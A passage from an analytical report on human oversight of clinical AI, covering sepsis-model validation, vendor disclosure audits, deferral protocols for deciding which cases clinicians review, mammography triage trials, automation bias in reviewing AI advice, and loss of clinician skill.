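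One likely reason for the gap is that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects infection already, so the model's measured accuracy could partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion. Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed this problem and lets each hospital tune the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The table gives the results with each site's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

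| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to trigger an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the outside figures broadly support the developer's reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The new version also beat the old one at every site. But the AUROC is little help to a clinician in judging how likely a flagged patient is to have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, mainly because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. At Michigan, about seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis.

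Headline figures leave out limits like the one in the last column. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. The model offers nothing usable for these patients, who made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

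Epic told TechTarget that the meta-analysis mostly covered its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate locally. That is a reasonable defence of the current product, but many organisations still use the old one. By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations used the original sepsis model in August 2025, while 95 organisations, which run 731 hospitals, used the new one. Without a version number in the disclosure, clinicians could not tell which results apply.

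### How much developers publish

Several groups have scored public disclosures against checklists, and the scores are low. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, combined 15 reporting guidelines into 220 items and checked Epic's documentation for 12 of its models. The median model satisfied 39% of the items. Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, graded the public documents for 14 radiology products certified for sale in Europe with a questionnaire. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%.

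The FDA's public summaries are no more complete. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 of them on 17 characteristics, such as the source of the training data and the accuracy measured. The average score was 3.3, and more than half of the summaries contained no performance figure. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, found that only 3.6% of 692 summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the test patients, so readers usually cannot begin to judge performance by subgroup.

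These audits check only whether an item is present, so a score doesn't show how well a product works or whether the reported figures are right. Epic's original AUROC, for example, turned out to be unreliable. A developer may also have given a hospital more information in private.

### Whether reviewers catch more errors

Disclosure is based on the assumption that reviewers who understand a system's weaknesses will catch more of its mistakes. The most closely related clinical experiments test explanations, which are meant to show why a model gave a particular output, and the results are discouraging.

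In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and asked them whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing the patient's breathing trouble. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Seeing an ordinary model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the predictions came with an explanation in the form of an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

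The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw these models' predictions, and by 9.1 points when they also saw explanations. The difference between the two could be due to chance. The explanations should have exposed the fault, because they often highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this systematic way.

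*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice to 220 physicians reading chest X-rays: marking the suspicious area or showing similar past cases. When the AI was right, marking the area made its advice more persuasive, and physicians were 93% accurate, against 85% with similar cases. But marking the area did not protect them from wrong advice, where accuracy was 24%, against 26% with similar cases.

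Experiments outside medicine support the same conclusion. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people predicted apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's inner workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A card with 31 fields could easily have the same effect.

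Telling people directly where a model fails has worked better. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 people detect fake reviews and classify satellite images and birds with an AI's help. Some also saw short descriptions of how the AI behaved on particular kinds of examples. The descriptions could improve accuracy, partly because people recognised the AI's failures and partly because they relied on it more where it performed well. But the participants were not clinicians, and these tasks differ from assessing a deteriorating patient with an incomplete record.

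None of these experiments tested a disclosure like the invented one above on clinicians making real decisions. ONC was therefore right that the clinical utility of its cards had not been demonstrated, though they may still have some. A warning that appears only when a patient belongs to a subgroup on which the system performs poorly seems much more likely to help than a card several clicks away. But it could also lead clinicians to distrust every score for chemotherapy patients and overturn more correct ones, so anyone testing such a warning needs to measure the false overturn rate as well as the catch rate.

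### Purchasers, auditors and courts

The best reply to ONC is that the cards mainly served the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, rather than the clinician at the bedside. Most of the public comments on the proposal opposed removing the cards, and Nonalgorithmic reports that some made this argument. A purchasing committee has weeks to read 31 fields and can refuse a product that lacks results for patients like the hospital's own. An auditor can later compare the product's measured performance with what was promised. In a lawsuit, a dated disclosure is evidence of what the developer knew and what it told the hospital.

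A Medicare pilot suggests why a purchaser would want the attribute that names who paid for a tool. The pilot, WISeR, uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will cover certain treatments, and it pays vendors partly out of the savings from denials. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human clinical review, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved. Those numbers don't show who was right in each case, but a buyer who knew how the vendor earned its money would have had good reason to check the requests the AI didn't approve.

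After 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital has much less leverage and is less likely to have the staff to run its own validation.

### Notice to patients

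Rules on what patients must be told mostly require notice that AI was involved, not an explanation of how it fails. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write clinical messages to include a disclaimer and a way to reach a person. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt, so even a quick review replaces the notice. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care, normally by the time treatment starts, and has no exception for human review.

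Dennstädt and colleagues expect European hospitals to make sure patients know when they are interacting with an AI system and to explain, on request, its role in a decision. The EU AI Act puts the first duty on the provider, which must design the system so that people are informed. The built-in notice can't inform patients if a hospital switches it off or hides it.

Telling patients that AI was used seems to reduce their goodwill only a little. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier and colleagues (2025) surveyed patients at Duke Health about replies to medical questions. Patients were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written the reply, but more than three-quarters were satisfied either way.

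Telling patients only that "AI was used" may not make care safer, because it gives them nothing to check. Patients often know things that are missing from their records, such as an allergy that nobody wrote down, so a more useful notice would list the facts the system relied on: "This recommendation assumes that you have no drug allergies and take no other medicines. Tell us before you start treatment if that is wrong."

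## Deciding which cases a human must see

A warning that a sepsis score works badly for chemotherapy patients helps only if somebody remembers it when such a patient arrives. Deferral builds the warning into the software. The AI, or a rule added to it, passes a case to a human instead of deciding it. Clinicians can then spend their time on the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong, but nobody checks the other cases before the decisions take effect.

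### From request to decision

Suppose a patient asks an AI system to renew a blood pressure drug, which Utah already allows, with escalation to physicians. Fixed rules first send anything outside the system's scope to a clinician, such as a request from a pregnant patient or a record without a recent kidney test, however confident the model is. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) planned for the same problem in British mammography by keeping both human readers for cases that the AI could not process or that fell outside its intended use.

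For the remaining requests, the system estimates how likely its answer is to be wrong. If the estimate is below a threshold chosen in advance, the AI's decision takes effect. Otherwise, the case goes to a clinician.

A hospital can also limit which answers the AI may give without human review. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow for prostate MRI in which only a confident negative is final. Uncertain negatives and all suspected cancers go to a radiologist. This prevents unreviewed false alarms, but any error the software makes alone is a missed cancer.

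### Coverage and selective error

Coverage is the share of cases that the AI decides alone, and selective error is the share of those decisions that are wrong. A stricter threshold usually lowers both. The table uses invented numbers for an AI that is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases. The last column assumes the reviewer from the earlier example, who corrects 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 2% of its correct decisions.

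| Cases passed to a human | Coverage | Errors the AI makes alone | Selective error | Share of passed-on cases the AI had wrong | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 500 | 5.0% | – | 500 |
| Estimated chance of error above 20% | 90% | 200 | 2.2% | 30% | 334 |
| Above 5% | 80% | 100 | 1.3% | 20% | 292 |
| Above 1% | 50% | 25 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 306 |
| All | 0% | 0 | – | 5.0% | 390 |

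The threshold with the lowest selective error doesn't give the fewest errors overall. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% sends the reviewer another 3,000 cases, of which the AI got 2.5% wrong. That is below this reviewer's break-even point of 3.2%, so reviewing these cases adds slightly more errors than it corrects.

The share of cases AI can clear without human review depends heavily on the patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reports that AI could clear an average of 42.3% of chest X-rays this way, but individual studies ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, largely because some used ordinary patients and others used groups chosen to contain more disease.

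### Estimating the chance of error

Choosing which cases to review requires a signal that separates likely errors from likely successes. The easiest to obtain is the model's own confidence, which for a language model can be a number it writes down or the probability it assigned to the words of its diagnosis. Neither worked well for Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*. They had a small language model diagnose 551 acute cases reconstructed from hospital records, and it was right in 84.0%. In the half with the highest word probabilities, it was right in 89.8%, a modest improvement. When they asked the model to state the probability that the evidence was sufficient, it gave 1.0 or 0.95 in more than 60% of cases, which makes it impossible to pick out the best half.

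Agreement across repeated runs did much better. Qiu and colleagues ran each consultation five times, and in the half of cases where the answers agreed most, the consensus diagnosis was right 98.9% of the time. But this takes five times as much computing, and a model that has learned something wrong about a disease can make the same mistake in every run.

Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs. The software measures how far a new case lies from the training cases, often using the model's internal representation of them, and defers to a human if the distance is too large. This can catch a child's scan sent to a model trained on adults. It misses ordinary-looking cases that the model gets wrong, and it may defer unusual cases that the model would have handled well.

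Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of diagnoses that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. The developer runs the model on 99 past cases with known diagnoses and scores each case by subtracting the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis from 1, so a case where it assigned 90% scores 0.1. If the 95th smallest score is 0.85, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis to which the model assigns at least 15%. If the model assigns 90% to pneumonia, the list has one diagnosis and the AI decides. If it assigns 55% to pneumonia and 40% to heart failure, the list has two and the case goes to a clinician.

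The method assumes only that new patients resemble the past ones, and nothing about how the model works. But the 95% is an average over all patients, including those the AI refers to a human. If 600 of 1,000 patients get a list of one, all 50 expected misses could be among those 600, which would make the selective error 8.3%.

### Estimating the human's chance of error too

A doubtful case is worth passing on only if the human is likely to do better. Learned deferral therefore trains the software on past answers from both sides. In the standard version, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) explain in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the best rule is to pass on a case when

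P(human is right | case) ≥ P(AI's top answer is right | case)

If the AI is 60% sure of a reading and radiologists get similar scans right 75% of the time, the radiologist should decide. If radiologists get only half of them right, the AI should, even though it is quite likely to be wrong. (In a clinic, the sensible response to a case that both sides find this hard may be another test, which the rule leaves out.)

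The human's accuracy also changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system tracks the human's recent performance and defers to the human less when that performance worsens. It beat ordinary learned deferral in their tests, but the humans were simulated.

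Results with real readers are mixed. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate and the radiologists alone 91.9%. Software trained to assign each case to one or the other reached only 92.0%. Adding a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5% while the AI still decided about 62% of cases alone. The gain is large, but the dataset was small and Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists into one average reader. Software given only the finding in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, did as well as software also given the AI's output. A fixed rule for each finding might therefore capture much of the benefit.

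Few hospitals have the records this training needs. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis assumes that expert answers are recorded for labelled cases and that the mix of patients doesn't change. It also acknowledges that it doesn't handle experts who are unavailable or change their behaviour.

### From CoDoC to mammograms that no radiologist reads

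The best-known medical example of learned deferral is CoDoC (Google DeepMind, 2023), which chooses between an AI's reading of an image and the clinicians' usual process. In a hypothetical workflow using past British mammograms, it cut false positives by 25%. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later applied similar ideas to staging liver scarring, and its system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%.

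Decision referral came slightly earlier and is simpler. The AI decides the mammograms it rates as clearly normal or highly suspicious, and radiologists decide the rest. Leibig and colleagues tested it in 2022 on past examinations from Germany, and it did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025).

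When 12 German screening sites used a version of it on live cases, radiologists still read every examination. The software tagged 262,055 of 461,818 examinations as normal, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them that full automation would have missed. Even with those misses, Eisemann and colleagues calculated that screening with AI would have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it, probably helped by a separate feature that prompted radiologists to look again at suspicious images they had passed. The study was observational, and radiologists chose when to use the software.

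A Spanish trial let software close low-risk cases with no radiologist involved, whereas the Swedish MASAI trial gave low-risk mammograms one human reader instead of two. The Spanish trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026), put 31,301 women's examinations through both ordinary double reading and the AI route. The AI route cut radiologists' readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 under double reading. But recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, more than the trial's margin allowed.

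The software closed 19,917 examinations, and 11 of them showed cancers that ordinary double reading caught, according to OncoDaily's summary of the trial. That is a selective error of about 0.06%, but cancer is so rare in screening that software that called every examination normal would have been wrong only 0.8% of the time. A more informative figure is 4.4%, the share that these 11 made up of the 252 cancers found by either route. Neither the 0.06% nor the 4.4% accounts for cancers that both routes missed.

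### Scoring whether the evidence suffices

In November 2026, Qiu and colleagues proposed a signal for deciding which cases a human must see, and a rule for when a hospital may rely on it. Their diagnostic model has four billion parameters, small enough to run on one machine inside the hospital. It takes a history, orders tests and prepares a diagnosis. The software then hides the diagnosis and the reasoning, and has the same model rate the remaining evidence on a five-level scale from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient".

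The software reads the probability that the model assigns to each level and corrects for the model's bias toward particular levels, measured on blank inputs. It then takes a weighted average to produce a score between 0 and 1. Hiding the reasoning keeps a persuasive but mistaken argument from raising the score. The extra step takes less than 0.3% of the time of a full consultation.

Before launch, the hospital applies the method to its own past cases with known diagnoses (between 120 and 300 cases in these tests). It ranks the cases by score, sets the threshold at the score that separates the top half from the rest, and keeps that threshold fixed. Qiu and colleagues choose the fraction in advance because searching for the most generous threshold that met the target gave worse results on new cases.

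The hospital then checks the diagnoses in the top half. It may accept such cases automatically only if a lower confidence bound on their pass rate, the share that are correct, reaches a clinical target of 95%. With m accepted cases, a pass rate of p and z = 1.645, the bound (known as the one-sided 95% Wilson bound) is

[p + z²/2m − z√(p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m²)] / (1 + z²/m)

If there are no errors, this simplifies to m/(m + z²), and the hospital needs at least 52 accepted cases. The rule of three would require about 60, so this test is slightly more lenient. With 150 accepted cases, the test allows three errors, which give a bound of 95.1%, but not four, even though the pass rate would still be 97.3%.

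The protocol has three tiers. The hospital first tests the evidence score from a single consultation. If that fails, it tests agreement across five runs, using the consensus diagnosis. If that fails too, clinicians review every case.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on 1,605 past cases from four collections. In the three public collections, the model questioned a simulated patient. In the fourth, it read liver cancer records from a Chinese hospital. They split each collection into calibration and test cases 200 times. The table shows how often cases ended in each tier.

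| Cases | Correct overall | Correct in the top-scoring half, one run | One run approved | Five runs approved | Clinicians review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions (551) | 84.0% | 98.9% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Acute abdominal pain (599) | 81.5% | 96.7% | 17.5% | 82% | 0.5% |
| Many specialties (274), target lowered to 90% | 48.2% | 55.5% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Liver cancer (181) | 92.3% | 98.9% | 28% | 0% | 72% |

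In the first collection, the top half contained only three of the model's 88 wrong diagnoses. The abdominal cases were harder to tell apart, and five runs raised the pass rate from 96.7% to 99.0%. In 3.5% of the splits for that collection, the protocol approved automatic acceptance, but the pass rate on the test cases fell below 95%. On the mixed-specialty cases, replacing the diagnosing model with a much stronger one raised the pass rate to only 86.1%, which was still too low.

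The liver result is weaker than it looks. Every accepted case was the more common of two cancers, and a simple search for cancer terms in the imaging reports was as accurate overall as the model. The model usually failed the protocol's approval test anyway, because the top half contained only 60 calibration cases and a single error among them is enough to fail.

The protocol's most useful feature is probably that it can send every case to clinicians when it cannot meet its target. The accuracy figures are less secure because they come from past records and mostly simulated conversations, and the model that made the diagnoses also marked them, though a larger model agreed with its marking in 99.5% of the acute cases. A 95% target is also low for many medical decisions. When Qiu and colleagues raised it to 98%, the protocol sent every case to clinicians in 85.5% of splits for the acute conditions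 and 88.5% for abdominal pain.

### Where deferral breaks

Deferral can't catch an error the system is confident about. One patient in the abdominal collection had gallstones with an inflamed gallbladder. The evidence scored 0.853, high enough for automatic acceptance, but the first run diagnosed only biliary colic, a milder condition. The other four runs were correct, so repetition would have helped. Repetition didn't help a patient with tuberculosis of the nervous system, for whom three of five runs obtained a positive tuberculosis test and still gave three different wrong diagnoses. And when Qiu and colleagues removed the radiologists' conclusions from the liver records, the system got some high-scoring cases wrong run after run. To find errors like these, someone has to check a sample of the cases the system accepted.

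Thresholds can also become outdated. In 2023 Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography AI at 12 London screening sites in shadow mode, with a threshold based on data from 2016. The AI recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked mammograms by risk as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, so the threshold was the problem. Resetting it lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10.0%. Equipment may partly explain the high rates, since in the team's older data the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same manufacturer.

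That threshold controlled recalls, but a deferral threshold based on the same kind of score could shift in the same way. Extra recalls are easy to notice, but if scores drift in the other direction, the software closes more cases by itself, and the clinicians' shorter queue may look like an improvement. A change in the mix of patients can cause similar problems. In the liver records, the pass rate approached or fell below 95% once the rarer cancer made up a fifth or more of cases.

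Deferral leaves reviewers with a harder caseload. In the German screening study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, removing the 59% of examinations tagged normal in the AI group would save only about 46% of the reading time, so a manager who cuts staff in proportion to the number of cases will leave too few readers.

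Reviewers' accuracy may change as well. In the acute collection, the AI was wrong on 31% of the deferred cases, compared with 16% overall. Errors that common should be easier to notice than rare ones, but cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people, and the invented table above ignores both effects. Because a reviewer shown the AI's diagnoses in such a queue would see a wrong one almost a third of the time, Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding the diagnosis by default and showing only the evidence and a warning that the case is unreliable. The clinician must then work out the diagnosis independently, which takes longer than approving one.

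## What happens when a clinician reviews an AI recommendation

Few systems hide the AI's answer this way. More often the clinician sees a recommendation, a marked scan or a drafted reply, and nothing takes effect until the clinician accepts it. This is the most common check on medical AI. Researchers have tested it more than most other checks and found that it works poorly when the AI is wrong.

### From the screen to the signature

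AI-drafted replies to patients show the usual order of events. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes software that displays the patient's message with the AI's draft below it. The clinician edits the draft or writes a reply from scratch. Before doing either, the clinician should open the record and check the draft against the patient's medicines, test results and history, but no step requires this, and the final click is the same whether or not the clinician has checked.

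Clinicians rarely get extra time to review AI recommendations. In a Viewpoint summarised by HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval. The software can also give clinicians more to review. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system, where the AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

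Disagreeing with the AI takes more work than agreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. To override it, the doctor has to reassure the patient and document why there will be no biopsy. If the doctor overrides the flag and the AI was right, the patient's cancer is diagnosed late and the doctor may be liable. A doctor who is 80% sure the nodule is a cyst could reasonably accept the flag.

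### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the AI didn't flag it (an error of omission).

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail the best-known experiment on the first kind, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

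| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in some ways, because no patient depended on the ratings. But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in a clinical product, which should have made the errors easier to notice.

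Language models have a similar effect on diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

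Physicians who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference, averaged over all six cases, was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If scores on the three clean cases were unaffected, scores on the three faulty ones were about 28 points lower.

Both experiments compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without AI. Part of each gap therefore reflects the benefit of right advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* makes a similar comparison, in which clinicians were 62.5% accurate when the software suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% accurate when it didn't. The chest X-ray experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described earlier, measures the harm more directly because it also recorded clinicians' unaided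 accuracy, which biased predictions lowered by 11.3 percentage points.

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews tested errors of omission by having ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is worrying because human readers are there to find the cancers that the AI misses.

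These problems also occur with human advice. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Clinicians' reviews of each other's judgments have presumably always had this weakness. A resident who hears the attending physician's diagnosis first may be no better at questioning it than a clinician who sees an AI's recommendation first.

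### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. Each physician handled 18 simulated patient messages, and four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one draft misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

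In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error in the AI-generated drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, yet 90% said they trusted the drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, some physicians must have edited the draft and left the error in, so a hospital can't treat an edit as proof of a real check.

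A catch rate of one-third would raise the illustrative reviewer's break-even error rate from 3.2% to about 5.7%. But the sample was small, and four errors can't represent everything that goes wrong in a draft.

In live use, clinicians discard most drafts. The New York staff used 19.4% of them. Hu and colleagues found rates between 12% and 20% in several other early deployments, and in one of them clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with few or no changes. Low use limits both the harm and the benefit. In one study in the review, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) likewise describes errors and superfluous detail that give physicians more to edit.

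Hu and colleagues also cover a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of the AI's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If drafts improve and clinicians start sending most of them, each remaining error will be more likely to reach a patient.

The kind of error probably matters too. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often correct details such as names and doses in notes that AI drafted from recorded visits. A wrong dose is visible on the page, but *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* points out that omissions and shifts of emphasis are harder to see. The case of the child with ketoacidosis fits this description, since only five of the 20 physicians noticed what was missing.

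### When clinicians filter well

Reviewers don't accept every AI recommendation, and in several studies their performance improved a good deal with AI advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) divided 200 written cases among nine primary care physicians. For each case, the physician wrote a management plan, saw an AI's recommendation, and then chose whether to revise the plan. The researchers graded the plans against BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference.

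The share of plans that followed the reference rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Grades improved in 51 cases and worsened in six. The physicians seemed to take the AI's advice where they needed it most. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases but only 7.5% of specialist ones, where adherence to the reference doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. In one case, a physician rejected the AI's premature suggestion to start thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test.

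These results are encouraging but say rather little about catching errors. Bergamaschi and colleagues report how often plans got worse, which was seldom, but not how physicians behaved in the cases where the AI was wrong. There was no comparison group that took a second look without AI, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. An AI did the grading, and a grader that penalises omissions will favour the long, thorough plans that language models tend to write. (The study came from Google, and both the recommendations and the grading came from its Gemini models.)

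*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI. In 9.1% of them, the pathologist had been wrong without the AI and was right with it, and more readings improved than worsened. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which statistical analysis could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who did not. The physicians therefore probably weren't copying the assessment, but this result doesn't show whether they caught its mistakes.

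Clinicians can also filter out correct advice. In a trial that Sánchez considers the most rigorous of its kind, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored so much lower than the model alone. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

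### Clinicians steer the models too

Clinicians also influence the AI. If a doctor types "I think this is pneumonia, what do you think?", the AI's answer may partly reflect the doctor's opinion.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a clinician's input changes a model's answers, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight language models, run at various settings for a total of 21 variants. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list added and an instruction to do its own analysis. The share of runs in which at least three of the model's diagnoses matched the clinician's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

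When the clinician's list came from an expert and contained the right diagnosis, all 21 model variants became more likely to include it, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain surely came from models repeating the list. When the list left out the right diagnosis, 14 variants became significantly less likely to find it. The drop averaged 5.4 points but ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model.

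The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could have led to a patient's death, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

When an AI repeats the diagnosis a doctor entered, the hospital can't treat their agreement as evidence that the diagnosis is correct. If the diagnosis is wrong and the AI presents it as its own independent conclusion, the doctor will feel more confident and the log will record agreement. The same problem occurs in a double check when the second checker has already seen the first checker's answer, except that here the doctor goes first and the AI second.

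### Loss of skill

Review depends on the clinician being able to do the task without the AI, and that ability may decline. In the main study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the video. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

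The study counted only the 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no control group over the same months, so the season, the mix of patients, or the reasons some patients were still examined without AI could explain part of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no second study that measured loss of skill directly, so the evidence for this much-discussed danger is still a single before-and-after comparison.

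Even if the effect is real, patients may not be worse off with AI. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, also in Sánchez's review, similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has the AI running may do much better than it would without it. The loss would matter when the system fails. It would also matter for review, because a doctor who has stopped searching the whole image is less likely to find what the AI missed.

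Sánchez suggests that hospitals evaluate regular audits of how clinicians perform unaided. This seems sensible, but unless the audits use stored cases, clinicians would have to examine some patients without software that might have found an adenoma.

### Can review be a failsafe?

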